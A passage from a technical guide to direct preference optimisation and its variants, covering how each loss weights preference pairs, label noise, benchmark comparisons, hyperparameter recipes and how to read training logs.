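which is zero unless the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. Yuan and colleagues found that DPOP also kept the preferred log-probability rising on the summarisation data.

Such a floor works well for one-token answers, because if No stays at 0.80 or above, Yes cannot exceed 0.20. It is much weaker for long responses. A 200-token refusal with a log-probability of −139 nats holds almost none of the total probability, so keeping that exact text at its old level barely limits compliant answers. The floor then helps only to the extent that preserving the probability of one refusal also preserves the probability of similar refusals. The SFT term has the same limitation.

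Sampling both responses from the current policy should weaken squeezing, because the rejected response then mostly contains tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and the downward push on such tokens is small. It does not remove entanglement and may increase it, since two samples from one model are often alike. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the model on pairs of its own responses. When they instead used human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal, written by a range of other models, the preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall. That run also used a learning rate five times lower, so the contrast between the responses may not fully explain the improvement.

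Reinforcement learning provides further evidence that fresh samples are not enough. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws new responses from the policy throughout training and lowers the probability of those that score below their group's average. Ren describes "lazy likelihood displacement" in GRPO, where correct responses gain little probability or even lose some. His remedy identifies the tokens in incorrect responses whose penalty causes this and penalizes them less. This raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models, which are newer than those in the refusal experiment.

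Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing a and b by their lengths before subtracting. The log-probability of the preferred response would then change in proportion to ‖a‖(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between the two gradients, so to first order it could not fall. They also suggest a loss that compares only the tokens that matter, and present both ideas as possible designs. Both would take more work than filtering, the first because it needs two separate gradients for each pair and the second because it has to learn which tokens matter. For safety data, the refusal experiment supports the simpler precaution of pairing refusals with compliant answers and leaving out pairs of two refusals.

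## Replacing the weight with another function of the margin

Many alternatives to DPO keep the log-ratio gap and replace only the logistic loss. For any loss ℓ(m) on one pair, the chain rule gives

∇_θ ℓ = ℓ′(m) · β · [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

The gradients of these losses have the same bracketed term as DPO's and differ only in the scalar weight w(m) = −ℓ′(m), so none of these losses removes the cause of likelihood displacement. They do change how much each pair contributes to a batch, and if the weight crosses zero at some value of m, the pair's margin stops growing there.

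### Deriving the weights

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss is the squared distance of the gap from a target:

( g − 1/(2β) )²

Substituting g = m/β gives (m − 1/2)²/β², so every pair has the same target margin of 1/2. The weight is (2/β²)(1/2 − m), which decreases linearly in m and is positive below the target and negative above it. The constant factor 2/β² is 200 at β = 0.1, but an adaptive optimiser cancels most of it.

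The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has a weight of 1 below m = 1 and 0 above it. SLiC-HF, a method from 2023, applies a hinge to the difference log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), with no reference policy. Its weight therefore stays at 1 until this difference reaches a chosen threshold. Pair C from the earlier table, which DPO treats as mostly learned, would keep its full weight.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell described in a note in 2023, applies label smoothing. It treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

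−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Its weight is σ(−m) − ε, the same as the average push that accidentally flipped labels produced in the earlier analysis, so the margin settles at the same value. Here, though, this happens for every pair, even one labeled only once.

Label smoothing does not undo the effect of real labelling errors. If a fraction η of labels is flipped, *ROPO* (2024) shows, DPO's fitted choice probability moves from its true value P to P + (1 − 2P)η. An 80% preference with 10% of labels flipped looks like a 74% preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which corrects this bias with the loss

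[ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO's weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so it adds a constant to DPO's weight, whereas cDPO subtracts one. Averaged over correct and flipped records in the proportions 1 − ε and ε, the robust weight equals the σ(−m) of clean data. For a pair with only one label, the robust weight never falls below 0.125 at ε = 0.1, and the loss has no lower bound.

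Other methods use the strength of each preference. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the margin, which makes the loss −log σ(m − Δ) and the weight σ(Δ − m). Their method, ODPO, sets Δ to a constant times an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' scores. The offset delays the fall in the weight but does not stop the margin from growing.

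Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains a reward model and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a factor that depends on the reward model's margin h for that pair. The factor is

σ(c·h) / σ(h) for h > −τ, and 1 otherwise

The coefficient c is above 1 when |h| is below the threshold τ and below 1 when |h| is above τ. The factor stays constant while the policy trains, so the weight is σ(−m) times the factor. With c = 2, the factor is 1.17 at h = 0.5 and 0.71 at h = −0.5, so a pair on which the reward model slightly disagrees with the label counts for less.

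Rho's method, MADPO, weakens obvious preferences only slightly, although it is meant to weaken them and strengthen subtle ones. If c stays above zero, the factor σ(c·h)/σ(h) approaches 1 for large positive h, not a small value as Rho states. For h = 4 and c = 0.5 it is 0.90, and even with c = 0 it cannot fall below 1/2. This limited weakening may be why MADPO's ablation found that most of the benefit came from amplification.

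All the weights so far stay well above zero for badly mis-ordered pairs. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, consider this a defect when labels are noisy. They use the influence function, which measures how far the fitted parameters move when a small share of flipped records enters the data. A loss is "redescending" if this influence returns to zero for the most extreme flipped records. DPO's weight approaches 1 for such records, and IPO's grows without limit. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence between observed and modelled choices with a different divergence. The influence of a flipped record then contains the weight

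σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)

which vanishes at both ends. At γ = 1 this is the weight that maximising the average choice probability would give. FocalPO reduces the weight of mis-ordered pairs in a similar but much milder way.

Dr. DPO seems to be redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier method is. They list its loss as −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(m)^(1/β′). Differentiating this loss gives each pair the weight σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m) divided by that average. This weight also vanishes for extreme outliers.

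The table uses ε = 0.1, an offset of 1, a MADPO factor of 1.17 and γ = 1, and omits the constant factor in IPO. The clipped line is the weight of the Huber loss, which behaves like IPO near the target margin but limits the weight of pairs far from it.

| Method | Weight | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| IPO | 1/2 − m | 2.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Clipped line | 1/2 − m, kept between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
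| Hinge | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative DPO | σ(−m) − ε | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| ODPO | σ(Δ − m) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| MADPO | factor × σ(−m) | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Hölder-DPO (influence) | σ(m)^γ · σ(−m) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Most of these weights fall as the margin rises, but they differ at extreme margins. At m = −2, the IPO weight is five times its value at the start of training, while the Hölder weight is less than half its starting value.

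### IPO's objection to the logistic weight

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive DPO and IPO from one objective, which maximises the average of Ψ(q) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Here q is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ). Raising q from 95% to 98% then increases Ψ about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and Ψ grows without limit as q approaches 1.

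If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large β is, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy on that pair. Small samples can produce the same result even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y_w, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time, and if only one person judges the pair, the data are always unanimous.

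IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1, so the optimum can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most e^(1/β). If the data compares only two responses and everyone chooses the same one, the gap is 1/(2β), which multiplies the odds by 148 at β = 0.1. If a share α chooses y_w, the optimal margin is α − 1/2. For the pair on which 62.2% of people agreed, that is 0.12, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

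RLHF has the same infinite optimum in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because trainers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so its scores stay finite. They also accept that early stopping can limit DPO's overfitting. Early stopping works well for an isolated pair, because the margin grows only logarithmically during training. Xu and colleagues measured gaps of more than 1,000 nats, which suggests that early stopping is less reliable when pairs share parameters.

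A finite target does not keep the whole policy near the reference either, because IPO, like DPO, evaluates the reference only at responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training with either method on Anthropic's dialogue preferences clearly lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on two mathematics benchmarks. The preference data did not cover the abilities that these benchmarks test.

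Rho objects to IPO's target margin of 1/2 because it is the same whether people preferred a response overwhelmingly or only slightly. With one label per pair, the loss cannot distinguish the two cases. If training on other pairs raises a correctly ordered pair's margin to 2, IPO pushes it back down three times as hard as it first pushed it up.

Studies also describe IPO's behaviour under label noise in conflicting ways. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of a flipped label is unbounded, but Xu and colleagues find that IPO tolerates noise well, because flipping 10% of labels moves its resting margin only from 0.5 to 0.4. Both can be right because the influence is large only for extreme margins, which IPO's target usually prevents.

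### Losses that change the margin itself

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the logistic function but changes its argument. If s_w and s_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses, its loss is

−log σ( β(s_w − s_l) − γ )

where γ is a fixed target margin. The weight is σ( γ − β(s_w − s_l) ), so it depends on how the policy ranks the pair per token, not on how far it has moved from the reference. The bracket changes too, because each response's gradient is now divided by its length.

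Dividing by length matters because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so length affects the margin. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and an update raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02 nats. The preferred response gains 6 nats and the rejected one 2, so the gap grows by 4 nats although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the rejected response is the longer one, lowering every token's log-probability also widens the gap. When the log-probabilities are averaged instead, both responses change by 0.02 nats and the gap stays the same.

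The length of the training responses can also affect when the model stops writing. A response continues at every token before its end, so in the example DPO pushes towards continuing at about 300 positions and against it at about 100. If the network treats these positions alike, the net push favours longer answers, though it is weak wherever the model was already unlikely to stop. When people usually prefer longer answers, many pairs push this way.

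Averaging over tokens gives each token of a 20-token response ten times the coefficient of each token of a 200-token response in the same pair. A single decisive error in a long response therefore receives little of the gradient. Dropping the reference model removes the term that tied the loss to the starting model.

KTO (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) scores single responses as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. It subtracts a baseline, estimated from the KL divergence, from each response's implicit reward and applies the logistic function to the result, u. Each response's weight is proportional to σ(u)σ(−u), a bell-shaped curve that is highest at u = 0. In pair A, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.0. With a baseline of zero, KTO would push the preferred response up with weight 0.248 and the rejected one down with weight 0.197, whereas DPO gives both a weight of 0.310. Because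 the two weights can differ, KTO changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

### Comparisons with every method tuned

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses after the same SFT stage, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. With GPT-4o as the judge, preference training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Reddit summarisation raised its win rate against reference summaries from 35.6% after SFT to 91.2% with DPO, 91.4% with IPO and 91.6% with SimPO. With 500 test posts, each rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the three methods are indistinguishable despite the different shapes of their weights.

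On a harder task, general instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0 on Arena-Hard when trained with DPO, 19.1 with IPO and 21.5 with SimPO, with confidence intervals of nearly 2 points on each side. It scored 20.9 with ORPO, which compares the log-odds of the two responses instead of their log-ratios to a reference. Four pointwise losses, which push each response up or down separately, gave scores between 13.5 and 17.3. Every loss that compares responses within a pair gave a higher score than every pointwise loss. If the type of loss made no difference, the probability of this separation would be 1 in 70 under a permutation test.

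Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, whereas pairwise losses ignore such shifts. They expect this to matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because a model can both shift the scores and rank the responses correctly on easy tasks, and can do neither on very hard ones. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but the result for 3-billion-parameter models was mixed. They did not include KTO, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about it.

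Xu and colleagues tested smoothed and clipped weights on three models, with five random seeds each. TPO-S adds label smoothing of ε = 0.05 to SimPO, and TPO-H uses a clipped line without a reference policy. The table gives percentage accuracy on IFEval after training on UltraFeedback. IFEval checks automatically, without a judge, whether responses follow instructions.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
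|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| cDPO | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| KTO | 64.2 | 60.4 | 72.2 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| TPO-H | 66.4 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| TPO-S | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

DPO, IPO and cDPO use the same gap and reference, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the weight. On average, DPO scores about one point higher than the other two. This lead may come from the settings rather than the weight, because the baselines ran at their published defaults, and the difference between DPO and IPO disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both.

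TPO-S has the highest mean on every model, but its lead over SimPO is clear only on Ministral, where the lead is 2.6 points. On the DeepSeek model it is 0.3 points, which is within the noise. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the finite resting point that smoothing creates. But they use a β of 0.1 and average log-probabilities over tokens, which puts the resting point at a difference of about 30 nats per token, far beyond that of any ordinary pair. When the two averages differ by at most 1 nat, the weight is almost constant, staying between 0.44 and 0.49. SimPO's published settings use a β of 2 or more, so the comparison probably changes β as well as adding smoothing.

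Their sweep over ε also gives little reason to think the resting point helps. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the final margin fell nearly fivefold, from 1,605 to 341 nats, but preference accuracy on new pairs stayed between 49% and 52%.

The difference is much larger in preference accuracy on mathematics, where SimPO scored 72.4% and DPO 47.0% with the DeepSeek model. This metric measures ranking accuracy, which SimPO's loss targets more directly than DPO's does. On IFEval, which scores the text the models write, SimPO leads DPO by an average of 1.2 points.

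### Matching the weight to the data

A weight that reaches zero, such as IPO's or cDPO's, is better suited to training for many epochs on a small dataset with one label per pair, because there are no opposing labels to stop the margin from growing. In a single epoch on a large, varied dataset, the logistic weight has less time to overfit, and the comparisons above give no reason to replace it.

When many labels are flipped, the choice between Hölder-DPO and Robust DPO depends on how clear the true preferences are. Hölder-DPO assumes that a flipped record would be very improbable under the correct model. This is reasonable if nearly everyone agrees on each pair, but it fails for the pair on which 62.2% of people agreed, where a flipped record still has a probability of 0.378. Fujisawa and colleagues report that removing the records their method flagged in Anthropic's data improved several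 alignment methods, so the weight may be most useful for finding labels to check. Robust DPO is better suited to unclear preferences because it doesn't assume that flipped records are improbable, but it needs a good estimate of the error rate and enough overlapping data for correct and flipped labels to oppose each other.

When the strength of each preference is known, ODPO and MADPO use it to emphasize different pairs. ODPO keeps widening the margin longest for pairs with the largest difference in quality, whereas MADPO is meant to strengthen the training signal from pairs with small differences. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and looked for the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the reference model. ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. However, the classifier that set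 the offsets also measured the reward, so ODPO had information about the test that DPO lacked.

Rho tested MADPO on Reddit summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter model. MADPO beat β-DPO, a method that adjusts β for each batch, by about 5% at ordinary sampling temperatures and by 11.3% at a high temperature. ODPO and MADPO each outperformed DPO in separate tests, but no experiment here compares them directly. Without such a comparison, we can't say whether clear pairs or subtle pairs generally deserve more weight.

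When two responses are nearly equal in quality, labeling the pair as a tie may work better than changing its weight. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst to form clear pairs, and the two with the closest scores to form near-ties. When they added the near-ties to DPO's training data with one translation in each labeled the winner, the policy stayed closer to the reference model, but translation quality fell at almost every distance from it.

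They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the Rao–Kupper model, which also gives ties a probability. For a pair labelled as a win, the weight is σ(log 3 − m), the same as ODPO's with a fixed offset of 1.1. For a tie it is

σ(log 3 − m) − σ(log 3 + m)

which is 0.67 at m = −2, zero at m = 0 and −0.67 at m = 2. A tied pair therefore pulls its margin back to zero from either side. With this loss, the near-ties no longer lowered translation quality, and the policy still stayed closer to the reference.

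## Setting up a run and reading its logs

Lambert thinks the choice between DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. The usual order is to choose a model, gather pairs, check their labels, store the reference log-probabilities, set β and the learning rate, train, and then judge the model's output.

### Starting model and reference

Runs usually start from an SFT model and use a frozen copy of it as the reference. Every margin then starts at zero, and a later reward of −0.2 means the model has become less likely to produce that response than it was at the start. TRL, an open-source training library, makes this copy automatically if the user supplies no reference, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. A different model can serve as the reference if it uses the same tokens, but the pairs then start with unequal weights, and the first loss is no longer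 a useful check on the setup.

If the model rarely writes anything like the preferred responses, a short SFT stage on those responses makes sense before DPO, unless they are worse than what the model already writes.

### Pairs

Public preference data is easy to obtain, but its responses may not resemble anything the model would write. Sampling from the model itself exposes its mistakes, but the responses must be generated and labelled. A third option is to pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's, which needs no judge. Lambert writes that around the release of Tülu 3 in late 2024, developers thought some responses had to come from the model in training, but that the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams later independently took both responses from outside models, the large and small Qwen3 models mentioned earlier.

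When a prompt has several wrong answers, it may help to use one with low probability under the reference model as the rejected response. Cai and colleagues drew eight candidates per prompt from each of five models and selected among them by log-probability per token under the reference model. They kept only prompts where the selected answers passed the same share of unit tests and had similar lengths. Choosing improbable answers instead of probable ones raised the trained model's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points for all five source models. This result seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, which should make improbable rejected responses more harmful.

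Some pairs should be set aside for testing. The split should be by prompt, because the same response can appear in several pairs.

### A label audit

Two people can check a random sample of about 200 pairs without seeing the recorded labels, with the two responses in random order. It is harder to decide how much disagreement to expect. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, two raters agreed 65% of the time when they compared summaries from two good policies, and 87% when one policy was clearly worse. If every rater picks the majority's choice with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so these figures imply q = 77% and q = 93%. For close pairs, nearly a quarter of labels may therefore go against the majority even if every rater is careful.

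A disagreement rate of 25% with the dataset is acceptable if the responses are close in quality. A rate near 50% suggests random labels, and a rate well above 50% suggests that someone has swapped the chosen and rejected columns. With 200 pairs, a measured rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

If a language model chose the labels, the audit should also check for that model's biases. Lambert mentions biases toward long answers and toward text that resembles the model's own. A quick test for length bias is to measure how often the labels favor the longer response.

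### Reference log-probabilities

Training code limits sequence length, and it is best to apply the limit before computing anything. TRL's default is 1,024 tokens for prompt and response together, and it cuts off the rest. This can remove the mistake that made a long response worse. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit, no response is left, and the pair contributes a loss of 0.693 and no gradient. For its OLMo 2 run, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) kept only pairs in which both sequences fit within the limit.

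The same study computed the reference log-probabilities of all training and held-out pairs once, before the first update. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory, since the reference model no longer has to be loaded during training. The stored values become wrong if anyone changes the prompt template, the tokenisation or the length limit. The reference model also has to stay fixed during the run. Precomputing helps less with LoRA, because switching off the added matrices recovers the reference model.

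### β, learning rate, batch size and epochs

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* identifies the peak learning rate and β as the most sensitive settings. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10^−6 after 150 warm-up steps, and they hardly tuned β. TRL still defaults to 0.1 and 10^−6, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls them the standard choices.

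Several open recipes now use β = 5 with length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. This value is not directly comparable with the usual β of 0.1 in standard DPO. For two responses of 200 tokens each, it has the same effect as a standard β of 0.025. The equivalent is 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and 0.001 for reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only the last improved on the starting model overall.

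The table compares these recipes with three others. *OLMo* (2024) is an earlier open recipe, *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) trains reasoning models, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes each model separately.

| Source | Models | Loss | β | Learning rate, in units of 10^−7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | up to 6B | DPO | 0.1 or 0.5 | 10 |
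| *OLMo* | 7B | DPO | 0.1 | 5 |
| *Tulu 3* | 8B; 70B | length-normalised | 5 | 5; 2 |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning models | 7B; 32B | length-normalised | 5 | 0.8; 0.7 |
| *Olmo 3*, instruction model | 7B | length-normalised | 5 | 10 |
| *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* | 1.5B to 8B | DPO | 0.01 | 7 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Mistral 7B; Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B | DPO | tuned, 0.01 to 0.3 | 1; 3 |
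| Cai and colleagues | 7B to 72B | DPO | 0.1 | 5 |

Copying a training recipe is reasonable only if the starting model is the same too. The two 7B models in *Olmo 3* share a loss, a β and a batch size, yet their learning rates differ by a factor of 12. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) likewise reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama 3.1 recipe used. Later studies often copy a recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the settings of the Olmo 3 instruction model, while *GAW-PO* (2026) keeps that model's batch size and schedule but runs plain DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10^−6.

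For a new model, a sensible sweep starts with learning rates from 10^−7 to 3 × 10^−6, increasing by a factor of about three each time, at β = 0.1. It then covers β = 0.03 and 0.3 at the best learning rate. A larger β makes the weight of learned pairs shrink sooner. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 10^−5 for LoRA and similar methods.

Most recent recipes, including *Olmo 3* and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), use batches of 128, usually with a learning-rate warm-up over the first 10% of updates. Geng and colleagues used batches of 32. Larger batches average out more label noise but allow fewer updates from the same data. A run can be short. Cai and colleagues had 24,248 pairs in batches of 256, or about 95 updates.

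One epoch is now the usual choice, though TRL defaults to three, the number *OLMo* used in 2024. A second pass repeats the same labels, which the model can memorise. Even one pass may be too many. *Olmo 3* reports that as training used more pairs, performance rose to a peak that depended on the task and then fell, so the team tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

### Evaluation

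The loss on held-out pairs takes little compute and can show overfitting, but TRL leaves evaluation off unless the user turns it on. Because this loss doesn't show what the model now writes, each saved checkpoint should also answer a fixed set of held-out prompts, and a judge should compare its answers with the starting model's, with each pair shown in random order.

When a language model judges the outputs, the wording of its prompt can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's in 47% of cases when asked only which summary was better, and in 54% when also asked to value concision. People preferred DPO's in 58%. It is therefore worth comparing a small sample of the judge's choices with human ones.

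Evaluation should also use the decoding settings that users will have, because these can change whether training appears to help. Cai and colleagues trained one 14B model with rejected responses from its own starting checkpoint. Its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.3% when it always chose the most probable token, but its average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.2% when it sampled.

The last measurement is the KL divergence from the original model, estimated on responses sampled from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues plotted it against reward every 100 steps in their film-review task, because a small gain in reward is not worth a much larger divergence.

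### Renewing the reference or the pairs

Replacing the reference model is worth trying when the weights on most pairs have become small but the policy still ranks many pairs wrongly. Doing so greatly improved accuracy in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Each replacement returns the loss to 0.693, so a jump to that value is expected.

TRL offers a gentler version that, by default, moves the reference's parameters 60% of the way towards the policy's every 512 steps. If log-probabilities changed in proportion to the parameters, each margin would shrink to 40% of its value, so a pair with a margin of 2.2 would drop to 0.9 and its weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.29. One epoch over 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 has only 469 updates, so the reference would never move at the default interval.

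New pairs are the better remedy when the model no longer makes the mistakes in the old rejected responses. One can test this by reading fresh samples, or by checking whether the policy gives the old rejected responses a far lower log-probability per token than its own samples. Lambert names stale responses as a leading explanation for why DPO has a lower performance ceiling than online reinforcement learning. He describes two variants that address this problem. Online DPO samples from the current model during training, and D2PO has a reward model label new pairs. Both bring back some of the work that DPO avoids.

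After either kind of renewal, the KL divergence should still use the original SFT checkpoint.

### The logged quantities

TRL logs four averages that matter most here:

- `rewards/chosen` is the implicit reward of the preferred response. Dividing by β gives the change in its log-probability in nats.
- `rewards/rejected` is the same quantity for the rejected response.
- `rewards/margins` is the first minus the second.
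- `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

The last of these is reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy. It is the percentage of pairs with a positive margin, so pair C from the earlier example would count as correct. Before the first update it should be 0% rather than 50%, because the two rewards in each pair are equal.

TRL also logs the average log-probabilities, as `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected`, and Twinkle's *DPOMetric* adds the reference model's values. These averages don't show how many pairs the policy ranks correctly or which pairs have the largest weights. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to write a custom loss with access to each pair's four log-probabilities, where computing the weight and the ranking takes one extra line of code each. If the loss is length-normalised, it also helps to check whether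 the logged rewards are divided by length.

Logs can be wrong. The sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* gives a margin of 0.0021, but its preferred reward of 0.0536 and rejected reward of 0.0322 differ by 0.0215. Of the two figures, only the larger is consistent with the logged loss of 0.684. Because −log σ(m) is a convex function of the margin m, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, which would be about 0.692 if that margin were 0.0021. The code probably multiplied by β twice, which would explain the factor of ten if β was 0.1.

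### An invented log

The figures below are invented for illustration. The run uses β = 0.1 and three epochs of 400 steps. The win rate compares the model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Step | Preferred reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy | Loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.693 | 0% | 0.693 | 50% |
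| 100 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 64% | 0.64 | 62% | 0.65 | 54% |
| 400 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 76% | 0.50 | 70% | 0.57 | 62% |
| 800 | −0.90 | −2.70 | 1.80 | 90% | 0.28 | 70% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 1,200 | −2.20 | −5.70 | 3.50 | 98% | 0.10 | 68% | 0.78 | 47% |

At step 100, the preferred responses have gained half a nat of log-probability on average, and the rejected ones have lost one. By step 400 both have fallen below their starting values, the preferred responses by an average of 2 nats and the rejected ones by 10, which matches pair A from the earlier table. The margin of 0.8 is positive only because the rejected responses fell further. The average loss is higher than pair A's 0.371 because pairs with low margins raise it more than pairs with high margins lower it.

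The win rate is at its best at step 400, so the falling preferred reward is no reason to stop there. Cai and colleagues tracked fixed pairs in six runs of their 14B model, and the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 7 to 11 nats in each run. With greedy decoding, all six trained models still solved more problems than the starting model. Neither the final margin nor the preferred log-probability reliably predicted which run would do best.

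In the later rows, the training figures improve while the held-out loss rises. By step 1,200 the held-out loss exceeds 0.693, the loss from assigning 50% probability to each response in a pair, although 68% of held-out pairs still have positive margins. The loss is this high because the policy has become confident in the wrong ordering of the other 32%. The checkpoint worth keeping is from step 400, at the end of the first epoch.

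### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stuck at 0.693 | Policy and reference share parameters, truncation has removed the responses, or the learning rate is too low | Train repeatedly on ten pairs. The loss should approach zero | If it does not, fix the reference or the length limit. If it does, raise the learning rate, then audit the labels |
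| Margin grows while output worsens | Probability is moving to responses outside the pairs, or the model is exaggerating length or formatting | Read samples from several checkpoints, and compare their length and KL divergence | Return to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate, and balance length and format within pairs |
| Both rewards fall | Likelihood displacement, often from pairs of similar responses | Check whether generated answers have worsened, and whether the most similar pairs fall furthest | If the answers are still good, carry on. Otherwise remove similar pairs or add an SFT term |
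| Training accuracy far above held-out accuracy | Memorised labels, or held-out pairs from a different source | Plot held-out loss by epoch, and test on pairs from the training source with new prompts | Train for one epoch, lower the learning rate, or add more varied prompts |
| A few pairs hold most of the total weight | Wrong labels, damaged text, or correct pairs that are too hard for the model | Print the 100 pairs with the largest weights and have people relabel them blind | Correct wrong labels, delete damaged pairs, and collect more examples like the hard ones |
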